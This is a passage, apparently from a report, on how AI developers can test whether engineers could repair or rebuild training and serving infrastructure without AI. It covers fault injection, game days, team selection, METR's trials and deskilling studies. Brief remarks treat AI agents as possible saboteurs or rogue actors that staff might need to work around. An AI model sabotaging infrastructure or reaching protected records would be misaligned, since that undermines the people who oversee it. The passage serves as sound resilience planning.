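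Researchers can imitate the effects of silent data corruption on small models by changing numbers on purpose. Altenbernd and Wiesner did this in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026), using models of 60 million to 1.3 billion weights. Some changes caused brief jumps in the error, some spread invalid values through the network, and some permanently altered the weights. When their detector flagged a suspicious update, repeating the last training step usually limited the damage. *TrainSDC* (2026) measures both the largest change in the error and the change that remains at the end, which separates faults that fade from those that do lasting harm. Organisers should therefore keep training for a while after they inject a wrong number, instead of checking only the next few steps.

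To find faulty servers, Meta runs the same short training job on each one and compares the checkpoints. Every server should produce identical numbers, so any difference suggests a fault. But making the results repeatable requires turning off some fast attention code, and a chip might fail only when it runs that code. Stress tests can miss faults too. OpenAI couldn't reproduce the errors on its bad Rockset server even after several weeks.

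A bad server could also make a correct rebuild fail. If a result looks strange, organisers should run the original component on the same machines before blaming the team.

### Small models as substitutes

The best evidence that small tests can reveal large-scale problems comes from *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023). Wortsman and colleagues studied two problems that others had reported in large models. One was the growth of attention scores. The other affects the scores, y, that a model gives to possible next tokens. The probability of token i follows

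log pᵢ = yᵢ − log Σ exp(yⱼ),

so if every score rises or falls by the same amount, the probabilities don't change. The scores can therefore drift a long way from the log probabilities before anyone notices.

Wortsman and colleagues found both problems in small models when they raised the learning rate, and the remedies that had worked in large models worked just as well. Organisers could test a rebuilt optimiser the same way, by training a small model at a range of learning rates with the original optimiser and then with the rebuilt one, and checking whether training becomes unstable at about the same learning rate.

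Researchers already knew about these problems, so reproducing them doesn't show that small models would have revealed them in the first place. The study has better evidence from two other cases, in which it was possible to predict an instability from how the sizes of the model's internal values and gradients changed with scale. This is encouraging, but two cases are not many. Small models also can't reproduce the effects of broken machines, slow networks or bugs in cluster software.

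Testing at a high learning rate may also mislead about how well a remedy works. In *Musec* (2026), small models trained with MuonClip, the combination of Muon and QK-Clip, did worse as the learning rate rose and sometimes failed to converge. Musec is a rival method, so its developers had some interest in MuonClip doing badly. A rebuild of MuonClip could fail such a test and still work at the learning rate a developer uses, which is another reason to test the original the same way.

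Small runs can also bring forward changes that a developer has scheduled for later. In one of the *Musec* experiments, the error jumped with every method near step 400, when three things happened at the same time: the learning rate rose by 52%, the batch size doubled, and the model began using text from further back. Meta doubled Llama 3's batch size for the second time only after 2.87 trillion tokens. A short test would end well before that point, so organisers should move such changes into the first few hundred steps.

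Even developers with enormous clusters rely on small tests. Salpekar and colleagues timed their new recovery method on 98,000 chips, but estimated its effect on the model's accuracy by extrapolating from runs on 256. They couldn't afford to repeat the large experiments, although some of the timings varied a lot between attempts. A rebuild test would have an even smaller budget, so its conclusions about model quality at full scale would nearly always be extrapolations.

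### Making a small cluster fail more often

Organisers can cause failures deliberately instead of waiting an average of 33 days for one on a 64-chip cluster. If they stop a process every 18 minutes on average, a five-day test includes 400 recoveries, almost as many as Llama 3's training run needed in 54 days. This shows whether recovery works but not how long it would take at full size.

The failures shouldn't come at regular intervals. *SPARe* (2026) simulates clusters of more than 100,000 chips using a failure pattern from earlier research, in which failures tend to bunch together. About 17% of failures follow the previous one within a tenth of the average gap, compared with 10% if failures were independent. A developer that has kept its logs could instead replay the failures of a real run, in the same order but faster. *FailBench* (2026) applies the same crash schedules to seven ways of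 dividing up training and eight recovery methods, so the results are comparable. Organisers could likewise apply the same schedules to the original component and the rebuild.

Organisers can test a job scheduler without any training chips, because it only needs messages from simulated machines that start, shut down or stop responding. They can imitate the distance between two buildings by delaying messages between two halves of a small cluster. This won't reproduce the congestion that occurs when thousands of chips send data at once, and a simulation includes only the problems its designers thought of. SPARe bases its failure rate on Llama 3's, which may be too low if Meta's figure of one failure every 18 minutes is right.

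Some routine checks need very little hardware. Argonne National Laboratory (2026) maintains its own version of a public training library and merged outside changes into it 46 times in seven weeks. Each time, engineers ran 50 training steps and checked that the error, gradient size and peak memory use exactly matched an earlier run.

The table lists the smallest test likely to expose each type of fault. These are mostly inferences from the cases above, since nobody appears to have compared small and full-size tests of the same rebuild.

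| Fault | Smallest useful test | What the test could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery restores the wrong data | A few servers, with hundreds of forced crashes | Recovery time at full size |
| A second failure during recovery | The same servers, with another crash before the restart finishes | Failures that spread through a real network |
| One slow chip delays the rest | A few servers, with one chip slowed on purpose | Unusual causes of slowness |
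| Long delays between buildings | A few dozen chips, with delayed messages | Congestion from thousands of chips |
| Slow connection at start-up, or sudden swings in power use | The full cluster | Problems that develop over weeks |
| An update changes the calculations | 50 repeatable steps on one server | Code that those steps don't use |
| A bug that certain inputs trigger, as with torch.sum | One chip, if someone knows the inputs; otherwise a long run on real data | Inputs that the run doesn't include |
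| A bug that depends on timing, as with libunwind | One server under its heaviest real workload for several hours | Bugs that need many servers to interact |
| Growing attention scores | A small model at several high learning rates | Instabilities that nobody has seen before |
| A safeguard that rarely runs | A short run with a lower limit | Whether the normal limit is right |
| The stack mishandles wrong numbers | A small model, with numbers changed on purpose | Patterns of error on real faulty chips |
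| A server calculates wrongly | The same short job on every server in the cluster | Errors that appear only in faster code or under other workloads |

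## Can deliberate faults and practice outages replace a full rebuild?

The hypothetical rebuild of a checkpointing service took 280 person-hours. Breaking the service on purpose (fault injection) and having engineers fix it might take less than a day. A game day is a scheduled exercise in which staff respond to a real or simulated failure. Both exercises test repair skills better than a rebuild does, but they can't show that people could replace a component they had lost.

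### Chaos Monkey, DiRT and the Wheel of Misfortune

After moving its service to the cloud, Netflix built Chaos Monkey, a program that disables randomly chosen servers while they are handling real customers. Engineers know it is running but not which server it will pick. Netflix (2011) compares this to puncturing your own tyre on a Sunday afternoon to practise changing it. The test is whether customers notice. To limit the harm, Netflix ran the program during business hours, with close monitoring and engineers standing by.

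Chaos Monkey mainly tests software. Netflix wanted its systems to recover so well that nobody would notice a server failing at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. As automatic recovery improves, engineers get less practice fixing failures.

Google's Disaster Recovery Testing, or DiRT, tests whether services keep running and whether staff can follow emergency procedures. Engineers started it in 2006 with role-playing exercises, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. *Weathering the Unexpected* describes the annual event it grew into, which lasts several days and involves hundreds of staff. Organisers have shut down data centres and offices without notice, and stop key experts and leaders from helping. An AI developer could exclude its AI agents in the same way. Technical staff review each test beforehand and prepare a way to undo it, and a command centre steps in if something goes wrong. Even so, DiRT has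 caused accidental outages and lost revenue.

Some of the problems it found were organisational and had little to do with code. In the first exercise, only one person found the emergency communications plan and joined the right conference call. More than 100 people called in during the next drill, but the line could hold only 40. In another test, data centre staff needed diesel for their generators and didn't know where to find the emergency spending procedure. An employee offered to put the six-figure bill on his own credit card. A rebuild test that starts with a prepared team and a written specification would miss problems like these.

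*Accelerating SREs to On-Call and Beyond* describes Google's "Wheel of Misfortune", an exercise in which staff talk through a failure without breaking anything. A game master prepares the failure, often a real one from the past, and two colleagues have 30 to 60 minutes to find the cause. They say what they would check, and the game master describes what they would see. There is no formal score, but everyone in the room learns whether the two knew where to look. The exercise depends on a game master who knows how the system would respond, and such a person may be hard to find if AI wrote the component.

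Google's engineers also practise on real systems. They take a copy out of live service, send it artificial traffic and break something. Once a quarter, the search team gradually cripples a cluster after everyone has predicted what will happen, so the exercise partly tests their understanding.

### Faults for an AI stack

Organisers could plant similar faults in a copy of a training or serving stack. In the table, a gradient is the set of corrections the training code calculates for the weights, and a reduction combines the gradients from many chips.

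| Fault | What organisers change | What staff might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted checkpoint | They swap two chips' shares of the optimiser's running averages | The training error jumps after a restart |
| Mis-scaled gradient | They give batches of different sizes equal weight | The model does slightly worse on some kinds of text |
| Tokenizer mismatch | They swap the numbers of two tokens in the serving stack | One word appears where another belongs |
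| Wrong reduction | They make one chip ignore the other chips' gradients | That chip's error slowly rises |
| Faulty sampler | They drop the most probable token at certain batch sizes | Odd words appear, but only at busy times |

The second fault is easy to introduce by accident. Suppose the code averages the gradient separately over a batch of 1,000 tokens and a batch of 3,000, then gives the two averages equal weight. Each token in the smaller batch counts three times as much as each token in the larger one.

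Some planted faults do almost nothing. Adam, a widely used optimiser, changes each weight by roughly

learning rate × m / √v,

where m is a running average of the weight's gradient and v is a running average of the gradient's square. If a fault doubles every gradient, m and √v both double and the change stays the same, unless the code also caps the size of the gradient. A team could "miss" this fault because it did no harm. Organisers should therefore run each fault beforehand and measure its effect.

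The test's organizers should never plant a fault in a model that the company intends to release. To test the serving stack, they can take a machine out of live service and replay recorded requests on it. They also need a sealed list of every planted fault and how to remove it, so that none stays in the code. Someone on the security team should have a copy, because a planted fault can look like sabotage by an AI agent.

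### One exercise from start to finish

Suppose 64 chips each hold a full copy of a small model and train on different documents. At each step, a reduction averages the 64 gradients so that every copy changes identically. Organisers alter the code so that one chip updates one layer using only its own gradient. That chip's copy of the layer slowly drifts from the others. If the chip's error rises by 0.32, the average error across all 64 chips rises by only 0.005, which is easy to miss on a graph.

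Restarting the run hides the fault for a while. The checkpoint contains another chip's weights, so all the copies match again after loading it, and then the drift starts over. An engineer who sees the error fall after a restart might wrongly think the problem is solved.

The organisers plant the fault at 9:00, bar AI help and don't tell the engineers on duty that anything is wrong. At 12:10 one of the engineers reports that a chip's error looks high. She suspects the hardware and moves the work to another machine. The move involves a restart, so it seems to help. At 15:00 a colleague compares the weights on two chips and traces the difference to the reduction. They correct the code 40 minutes later.

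| Measure | How organisers score it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | From planting the fault to the first report of a real symptom | 3 hours 10 minutes |
| Time to locate | From that report until someone identifies the faulty code | 2 hours 50 minutes |
| Correctness of repair | Three checks | 2 of 3 |
| Quality of explanation | Four questions | 3 of 4 |

The three checks are that all 64 copies still match after 500 more steps, that training is as fast as before, and that the run resumes from a checkpoint saved before 9:00. The engineers failed the third check because they used the latest checkpoint. The drifting chip's gradients had gone into the average that the other 63 chips used, so every checkpoint saved from 9:00 on was slightly wrong.

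The four questions are what was wrong, why restarting seemed to help, which checkpoints the fault affected and how to catch it next time. The engineers got the third wrong. Organisers should report the four measures separately, because a high score for speed shouldn't make up for a bad repair.

How quickly people notice a fault means little if they know one is coming that day. Organisers could instead announce that they will plant some faults over the next three months, plant none on most days, and count the false alarms. The count matters because a team that raised an alarm every morning would notice faults quickly, but people would learn to ignore its alarms.

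### What a repair leaves in place

Planted faults are easier to mark than a rebuild because the organisers already know the cause. They also take little enough staff time to repeat. If each exercise takes 16 person-hours, including preparation, 17 would fit into the 280 person-hours needed for one rebuild. If staff would miss 20% of such faults and the results are independent, there is a 98% chance that they would miss at least one in 17 exercises.

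But someone who repairs a component has clues that a rebuilding team lacks. In the example, the 63 healthy chips showed what the other chip's weights should have been, and the surrounding code showed where the reduction happened. A team that had lost its communication software would have to decide which chips exchange which data, in what order, and what to do when a link breaks. An engineer who can recognise a wrong average may not know how to calculate it correctly and quickly across thousands of chips.

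Some repairs need even less knowledge. Anthropic stopped two of its three serving faults in 2025 by reversing recent changes. If the version history shows the line that organisers altered, engineers can fix the fault without understanding it, so organisers should hide the change.

One of Google's training classes comes closer to a rebuild. Students imagine that everyone who runs Google News has disappeared on a cruise, and they have to work out how the service operates by tracing a request through the running system and drawing a diagram of what they find. AI developers could use the same exercise for code that no employee wrote. But the students have a working system to examine, which a rebuilding team might not. No published study appears to have given the same engineers both a repair and a rebuild, so it is unclear how well success at one predicts success at the other.

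Planted faults may also be easier to fix than real ones. Surfing Complexity (2026) points out that real systems are rarely fully down. They get worse or better while people work on them, and the trouble often spans several teams' services, so no one understands all of it. Organisers can imitate this by making a fault worse over an afternoon, or by planting one whose symptoms appear in another team's component, but they can only plant faults they have thought of.

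### When AI responds to the incidents

Engineers have traditionally learned to repair systems by dealing with real failures, but AI now does some of that work. Stevens (2026) reports in *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* that agents are helping smaller teams find root causes and patch faster.

Kalache (2026), in *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems*, argues that letting AI handle incidents will leave people unprepared for the worst failures. Kalache, a former reliability engineer at LinkedIn, says engineers safely learn how their systems behave by handling routine incidents. If AI resolves those, people will face only the incidents that AI couldn't solve, and with less practice than before. The human-factors researcher Lisanne Bainbridge gave a related warning long before AI agents existed. In a passage quoted in an InfoQ talk, she wrote that automated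 systems were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

Kalache also worries about who will help the engineer on call. In Maestro's *AI Fails Like We Do* (2026), he says responders used to find whoever wrote the broken code and sit down with them. They can still look up the listed author, but that person may have had an AI write the code and never learned how it works.

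Kalache has a commercial interest in this argument because he works for Rootly, which offers incident drills with another company, Uptime Labs. InfoQ's *AI Is Transforming Incident Response* (2026) makes much the same argument and recommends game days, but it is based on a discussion that Uptime Labs hosted.

A frontier developer has to plan for times when its AI is unavailable or under suspicion, so its engineers need practice at handling incidents without it. If the serving stack fails, for example, they may lose the assistant they would have used to diagnose it. Google found a similar problem when DiRT simulated an earthquake. Staff needed to redirect alerts to other offices, but the system for doing that was affected by the same outage. Ordinary software companies may have less reason to practise without AI if, as it improves, any incident it can't solve will probably defeat a well-practised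 engineer too.

AI also still makes mistakes that people need to catch. Palcuie (2026), in *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, describes how Anthropic's reliability engineers use Claude, and finds it extremely good at reading logs but weak at telling causes from correlations. In one case, according to daily.dev, Claude mistook a broken cache in the serving stack for a shortage of capacity. The two problems look similar because chips that can't reuse earlier results do more work and appear overloaded. A broken cache would make a good planted fault, because adding chips would relieve the symptoms without fixing it.

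There is little evidence on whether engineers are losing their skills. TechTarget's *Datadog shops* reports that the games company Krafton, whose engineers use AI assistants during incidents, cut its average detection time from 8.8 minutes to 1.6 and its average repair time from 53.5 minutes to 10.3. There was no comparison group, and a Krafton engineer credited the company's response process rather than AI. Faster repairs also don't show how well the engineers would do without AI.

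InfoQ mentions research in which people performed much better with a correct AI diagnosis than without AI, and much worse with a wrong one, but it gives no figures and doesn't name the study. Even if the finding is sound, it concerns how people perform while using AI, not whether they lose skills over time. Shen and Tamkin's experiments are more relevant because they found that AI use impaired debugging, but their participants were learning a new programming library rather than handling incidents.

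No controlled study appears to have tested Kalache's claim directly. A developer could test it by randomly assigning some engineers to handle routine incidents by hand for six months while others use AI. Both groups would then face the same planted faults without AI. In a separate exercise, organisers could give engineers a plausible but false AI diagnosis and measure how long they take to reject it.

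Unplanned outages of AI tools could also provide evidence, but nobody seems to have published measurements of how these outages affect repairs. *Harness Resilience* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, proposes fallback tools, recovery procedures for people and a plan for evaluating them. OpenAI's September pause would have been a good chance to collect this data, at least on losing the strongest models. A developer could prepare for the next outage by recording how long common repairs take now.

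### Practising what the cluster does by itself

In large training clusters, software already handles most failures. It detects that a job has stopped, replaces the suspect machine, loads the latest complete checkpoint and restarts. While Llama 3 was training, Meta's engineers had to make a significant intervention only about once every 18 days. ByteDance's published recovery system can remove a whole group of machines when it can't quickly identify the faulty one. Training then resumes sooner, but engineers get less practice at finding the faulty machine.

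Organisers should concentrate on the problems that people still have to deal with: crashes that continue on healthy machines, wrong numbers that trigger no alarm, and jumps in the training error that may or may not matter. They should also have engineers practise routine recovery by hand, since the recovery software may fail. For example, they could switch off that software on a small cluster for an afternoon, crash a machine, and have engineers find the machine, choose a checkpoint and restart the job.

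### From a conversation to a rebuild

DiRT's organisers recommend starting small. Their first tests were safe but not always useful, and they moved on to larger outages as more teams joined. A developer could do the same, using small exercises to decide whether a larger one is worthwhile. The thresholds below are suggestions.

| Stage | What happens | Result that justifies the next stage |
|---|---|---|
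| Discussion | Two engineers talk through a failure with a game master for an hour | They look in the right part of the system and suggest sensible checks |
| Announced faults | Engineers repair ten planted faults in an isolated copy, without AI | They repair at least eight correctly |
| Unannounced faults | Organisers plant faults without notice and bar AI agents and the main expert | Staff notice most faults within an agreed time, with few false alarms |
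| One missing function | A team rewrites a deleted function in a day or two | It passes the hidden acceptance tests |
| Full rebuild | A team replaces a whole component over several weeks | This is the last stage |

If a team fails at one stage, the developer should usually fix the problem before moving on. O'Reilly suggests that a team has lost its understanding of a system if no engineer can explain the data flow in ten minutes. This is only a rule of thumb, but a team in that position probably needs better documentation more than a three-week test.

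The third stage is an exception because people can be slow to notice faults and still be good at writing software. A developer that only wants to know whether work could continue can skip it. A developer that has a trusted backup and mainly cares about repairs can stop after the third stage.

DiRT also avoids pointless tests. If a team already knows its service would not survive an outage, organisers record a failure without causing one, but no team can claim a pass without taking the test. The same rule could apply to rebuilds. A department that admits it couldn't rebuild its kernels without AI could accept a recorded failure and start training people, but one that says it could would still have to take the test.

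## Who should take the test, and how many teams are needed?

If the four engineers who maintain a checkpointing service rebuild it, the developer still won't know whether their colleagues could do so if those four left. Organisers therefore need to choose the team as carefully as the component.

### Insiders, newcomers and outsiders

Testing insiders, the people who work on the component, shows how much they carry in their heads. METR's 2025 paper *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* suggests this can be a lot. The 16 developers in its trial had worked on their projects for five years on average, and they often complained that AI tools lacked their undocumented knowledge. One said a model couldn't know that a line had to stay because an unusual case required it for compatibility with older versions. But insiders have gaps too, and another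 developer learned from an AI tool that the project already had a function for the kind of test they were writing.

Newcomers work for the same company but not on the component. They know the company's tools and habits but have to learn about the component from its records, so their results show how much people can learn from those records. Outsiders come from other organisations, so their results show how far people can get with public knowledge.

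Losing AI may affect insiders least. In METR's trial, AI slowed developers down more on familiar kinds of task, although METR warns against relying on comparisons between parts of its data. If the pattern holds for newer tools, a test that uses only insiders will underestimate how much everyone else depends on AI.

### Six combinations

Every team receives the specification. Organisers can also give half the teams of each type the company's other documents about the component, such as design notes and incident reports, which makes six combinations of team type and documents. The table gives invented median rebuilding times, in hours, for five components with a time limit of 400 hours.

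| Component | Insiders without documents | Insiders with documents | Newcomers without documents | Newcomers with documents | Outsiders without documents | Outsiders with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data loader | 150 | 140 | 190 | 170 | 200 | 180 |
| Checkpointing service | 170 | 160 | Over 400 | 390 | Over 400 | Over 400 |
| Job scheduler | 290 | 160 | Over 400 | 200 | Over 400 | 230 |
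| Graders | 180 | 170 | 230 | 210 | Over 400 | Over 400 |
| Serving kernels | Over 400 | Over 400 | Over 400 | Over 400 | Over 400 | Over 400 |

Anyone competent can rebuild this data loader, so the developer could hire help in an emergency and should spend its testing budget on something else.

The checkpointing service depends on what a few people remember. Its documentation saves newcomers little time, so the developer should improve it and train more people before any of those few leave.

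The job scheduler's documentation is good, and even insiders need it. The developer should keep a copy that stays available during an outage and that a rogue agent can't access.

Newcomers can rebuild the graders without documents, but outsiders can't do it even with the documents. Staff may have picked up knowledge at work that nobody wrote down, or the outsiders may have spent too much of their time learning the company's tools. Giving outsiders a week with the tools before the test starts would help distinguish these explanations.

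If nobody finishes the kernels, the engineers may lack the skill, but the specification could also be wrong or the time limit too short. To find out which, organisers can give the same specification and time limit to a team that is allowed to use AI. If that team succeeds, the engineers without AI probably failed because they lacked the skill.

Differences in ability can make the results misleading. Kernel maintainers are usually specialists, so they may beat newcomers just because they write kernels every week. Chan and colleagues say studies comparing people with and without AI should state their participants' skill levels, because the results depend on them. Organisers should choose newcomers and outsiders who do similar work on other systems, and give everyone the same short programming exercise before the test.

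### Taking away the expert

Some components depend on one expert. Organisers can find out how much by having one insider team work with that expert and a similar team work without them.

The expert shouldn't write the specification for this test, because a good one from them would contain much of the knowledge the company would lose if the expert left. Someone else should write it from the code and existing records, and the expert should check only that the acceptance tests are fair.

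If the team without the expert runs out of time, organisers can bring the expert in for a day and record every question the team asks. If the team has been stuck for a week and can continue once the expert explains how the service orders its writes, the company learns that it needs to document that ordering.

### Who agrees to work without AI?

Asking for volunteers is the simplest way to find a team, but METR's experience suggests that people willing to work without AI are unrepresentative.

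In its 2025 trial, METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each of 246 tasks. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. METR noted that developers who relied heavily on AI might have been less likely to join, but found no clear evidence that this had affected the result.

By METR's next trial, developers' reluctance to work without AI had become a serious problem. The trial began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) explained why it considered the results unreliable. More developers were refusing to take part because they would have to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One developer compared working without it to "trying to get across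 the city walking" after getting used to Uber. Another finished none of the tasks on which METR had prohibited AI. METR had also cut its pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to take part.

The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, and the new ones took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks the true time savings were probably larger, because the trial was missing the people and tasks that AI helps most.

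A rebuild test that relies on volunteers would miss many of the engineers who no longer write code by hand, which would make the staff look more capable than they are. Suppose 40 of a developer's 100 engineers still write code by hand, and 70% of them could rewrite a deleted function without AI, compared with 20% of the other 60. The success rate across all 100 would be 40%. If half of the first group volunteered but only a tenth of the second, the expected success rate among volunteers would be 58%.

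METR is considering other designs, such as paying more for shorter, more intense experiments, giving everyone a fixed task, or having each person use AI for all their tasks or none. A rebuild test already sets a fixed task, so participants can't withhold hard tasks. But it also bars AI for the whole exercise, and METR expects that kind of design to discourage even more people from taking part.

People can also leave after they learn which group they are in. In 2025, METR helped organise a hackathon, a short programming contest, in San Francisco. The Decoder's *"Man vs. Machine" hackathon split teams into human and AI-assisted* reports that organisers randomly chose which of the 37 teams could use AI. Each side had three finalists, and a team with AI won. The event's page, *Man vs. Machine*, told people before they registered that half the teams would have to work without AI, so anyone who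 strongly disliked the idea could decide not to register.

An even split in the final is hard to interpret without knowing how many teams on each side finished. Suppose all 19 AI teams finished, but six of the 18 human teams left early. The three finalists from each side would be 25% of the human teams that finished and 16% of the AI teams, so people working by hand would seem to have done better. As a share of all the teams assigned to each side, they would be 17% and 16%. Organisers of a rebuild test should therefore report results for every team they assigned.

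Asking staff how well they would manage without AI cannot replace a test, because people can misjudge how much AI helps them. After METR's first trial, developers believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time, although it had slowed them down. In a survey published in May on how much AI had increased the value of people's work (METR, 2026), METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group examined, perhaps because they knew how wrong such estimates had been.

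### Random selection and short notice

A developer can avoid some of METR's difficulties because it employs the people it wants to test. It can pick engineers at random and make the exercise part of their job. Some will have good reasons to be excused, so organisers should report how many didn't take part and how much their absence could change the result. If 20 engineers are picked, five are excused and 12 of the other 15 pass, the success rate is 80%. If all 20 had taken part, it could have been anywhere from 60% to 85%.

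Engineers who didn't choose to take the test may try less hard than they would in a real emergency, or secretly use AI. Even among METR's paid volunteers, 54 screen recordings showed three instances of cheating.

In an outage, a developer would choose its best available people. To test whether work could continue, it should therefore hand-pick a team, leaving out anyone who might be unavailable. It should draw names at random if it instead wants to know how well its engineers have kept their skills.

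Organisers could announce the dates well in advance, then choose the component and the team at random on the first morning. Taking engineers away for several weeks without warning would disrupt their other work. But if staff knew the component a month ahead, they could study its code and practise rewriting it, and organisers would learn little about other components from the result. If staff knew only the dates, they could prepare only by practising programming without AI, which would be useful anyway.

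Some preparation is realistic if the company would have time for it in an emergency. Organisers could give one team two weeks to practise on other code before the test, and test a similar team without practice. If the practice makes a large difference, the engineers' skills are probably rusty but recoverable. The company could then include two weeks of practice in its recovery plan, provided it can survive the delay.

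### What five passes prove

Suppose a share f of all possible teams would fail the test. The chance that n randomly chosen teams all pass is (1 − f)ⁿ, the same calculation as for components drawn at random. The highest failure rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, but it is poor for small numbers of teams.

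| Teams, all of which pass | Exact upper limit on the failure rate | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |

If all five teams pass, the developer still can't rule out that as many as 45% of its teams would fail. If one of the five fails, that limit rises to 66%. Both limits assume that the results are independent, but all five teams may pass because the specification accidentally gives away the hardest part of the design.

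In an emergency, a company needs only one team to succeed. If 45% of teams would fail, three independent teams working at the same time would have a 91% chance of at least one success. Real teams would be less independent, because they would share the same documents and probably the same misunderstandings. If only four people know a component and all four take the test, there are no other insiders to generalise to, and the remaining uncertainty is whether those four would succeed again.

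Comparing types of team takes more teams than most developers could spare. Suppose three insider teams pass and three newcomer teams fail. If the type of team made no difference, all three passes would go to insiders one time in 20, so this result is reasonable evidence of a difference. With two teams of each type, both passes would go to insiders by chance one time in six. Testing three teams for each of the six combinations would take 18 teams, or 72 engineers in teams of four.

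A developer with a smaller budget can run the combinations one at a time, starting with newcomers who have the documents. If they pass, insiders could probably pass too, and the company could cope with losing its experts. If they fail, a team of insiders should try next. If the insiders pass, that would suggest the newcomers failed because of missing records. If the insiders also fail, that would suggest a more general lack of skill or a badly designed test.

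### Many small tasks

Organisers can get more results from the same people by having each rewrite many separate functions. But an engineer who does well on one function will probably do well on the next, so 100 results from five people contain much less information about the whole staff than 100 results from 100 people.

If N engineers each complete m tasks, and the correlation between two results from the same engineer is ρ, the results are worth about

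Nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With five engineers, 20 functions each and a correlation of 0.3, the 100 results are worth about 15. Giving each engineer 1,000 functions would still leave the total below 17, because the developer would know those five people extremely well and nobody else. Adding engineers is therefore better than adding tasks, at least for estimating how the whole staff would do. The engineers should also get different functions where possible, or an unusually easy set will flatter everyone.

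Repeated tasks are more useful for detecting a change in the same people. Researchers can compare each engineer's results with their own from last year, so lasting differences in ability between engineers matter less. Medical researchers have used this approach to study whether doctors lose skills when they work with AI.

### How quickly do skills fade?

In Poland, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors who performed colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera. Their four centres had introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the screen. The researchers compared procedures done without the tool in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and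 clinical reasoning, gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall. This study was the only direct evidence of lost skill that the review's search found.

The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. In *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out that the number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382 after the tool was introduced. Busier doctors may have been more tired or had less time for each patient. He also doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests the doctors may only have changed their habits. Allan Tucker of Brunel University adds that the endoscopy department went through major changes in the middle of the study.

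The researchers told The Hospitalist that the fall appeared in several centres and among most of the doctors, which they took as a sign of a real change in behaviour. They also found a larger fall in centres that started with higher detection rates. But chance can produce that pattern, because a centre that has an unusually good three months will tend to do worse in the next three. In a later reply to critics, they described their work as hypothesis-generating and called for proper trials.

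*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, found no loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after their use of an AI tool. The analysis accounted for how results from the same doctor tend to be similar. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before using AI and 27.2% afterwards. Of all 13 doctors, six did worse afterwards, five did better and two stayed about the same.

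The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using AI. But their trial can't rule out a lasting loss, because its confidence interval for the experienced doctors is compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%.

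AI developers resemble the Polish centres more closely, because their engineers use AI every day and would lose it suddenly. If the Norwegian explanation is right, those engineers might be slow for the first few days of a rebuild and then recover. But spotting growths on a screen differs too much from designing a checkpointing service for us to estimate programmers' rate of skill loss from either study. The evidence on programmers is mostly anecdotes, such as the engineer quoted by Futurism who was frightened to find he had forgotten how to do a routine programming task, along with Shen and Tamkin's experiments with people learning a new library.

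### How often to repeat the test

This evidence is too weak to base a schedule on skill loss alone. A yearly rebuild of the riskiest component is a reasonable starting point, partly because kernels and other fast-changing parts may be different a year later. Organisers should test sooner if the main expert leaves, if AI rewrites the component, or if agents take over work that the staff used to do by hand.

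Full rebuilds are too rare to show a gradual decline. Reliably detecting a fall as large as the Polish one, from 28.4% to 22.4%, would take about 820 independent results from before the fall and 820 from after it. Small timed exercises are more practical. Each engineer could spend half a day every three months rewriting a function without AI, and organisers could compare the times with that person's earlier ones. They should assign the functions in random order, so that they don't mistake a set of easier functions for an improvement in skill.

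Repeating the exercise will also make people better at it. This helps the developer, but regular participants will gradually stop representing everyone else, so each round should include some engineers who have never taken part. A newcomer team can't repeat a full rebuild of the same component, because by the end of the first attempt its members know the design almost as well as insiders do.

Practice may also reduce the need for frequent tests. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), a letter about the Polish study, argues that people naturally practise a task less when a tool does it reliably, and that this is harmful only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the tool fails. It recommends scheduling periods of work without AI and keeping separate records of performance with and without it.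 A developer could test this by randomly assigning some engineers to work without AI one day a week. If they rewrite functions faster than their colleagues after six months, the practice is probably working, and the developer can decide whether the improvement justifies a day a week without AI.

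## What would a test cost, and who would run it?

A four-week rebuild of one component by three teams would cost a frontier developer roughly $5 million, and its engineers' time would be the largest expense. The estimate comes from a simple formula:

cost = wT + wP + cG + S + v(T + P)

T is the number of hours the teams spend on the test, P is the number of hours other staff spend preparing and refereeing it, and w is what an hour of staff time costs the company. G is the number of chip-hours, c is the price of each, and S is the cost of security. The last term covers the work staff would have done instead. A developer pays them whether or not it runs a test, so this lost work is the real cost of their time. Their pay is a reasonable minimum for the value of that work, and v is how much more an hour of it is worth than the pay for that hour.

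### What engineers and chips cost

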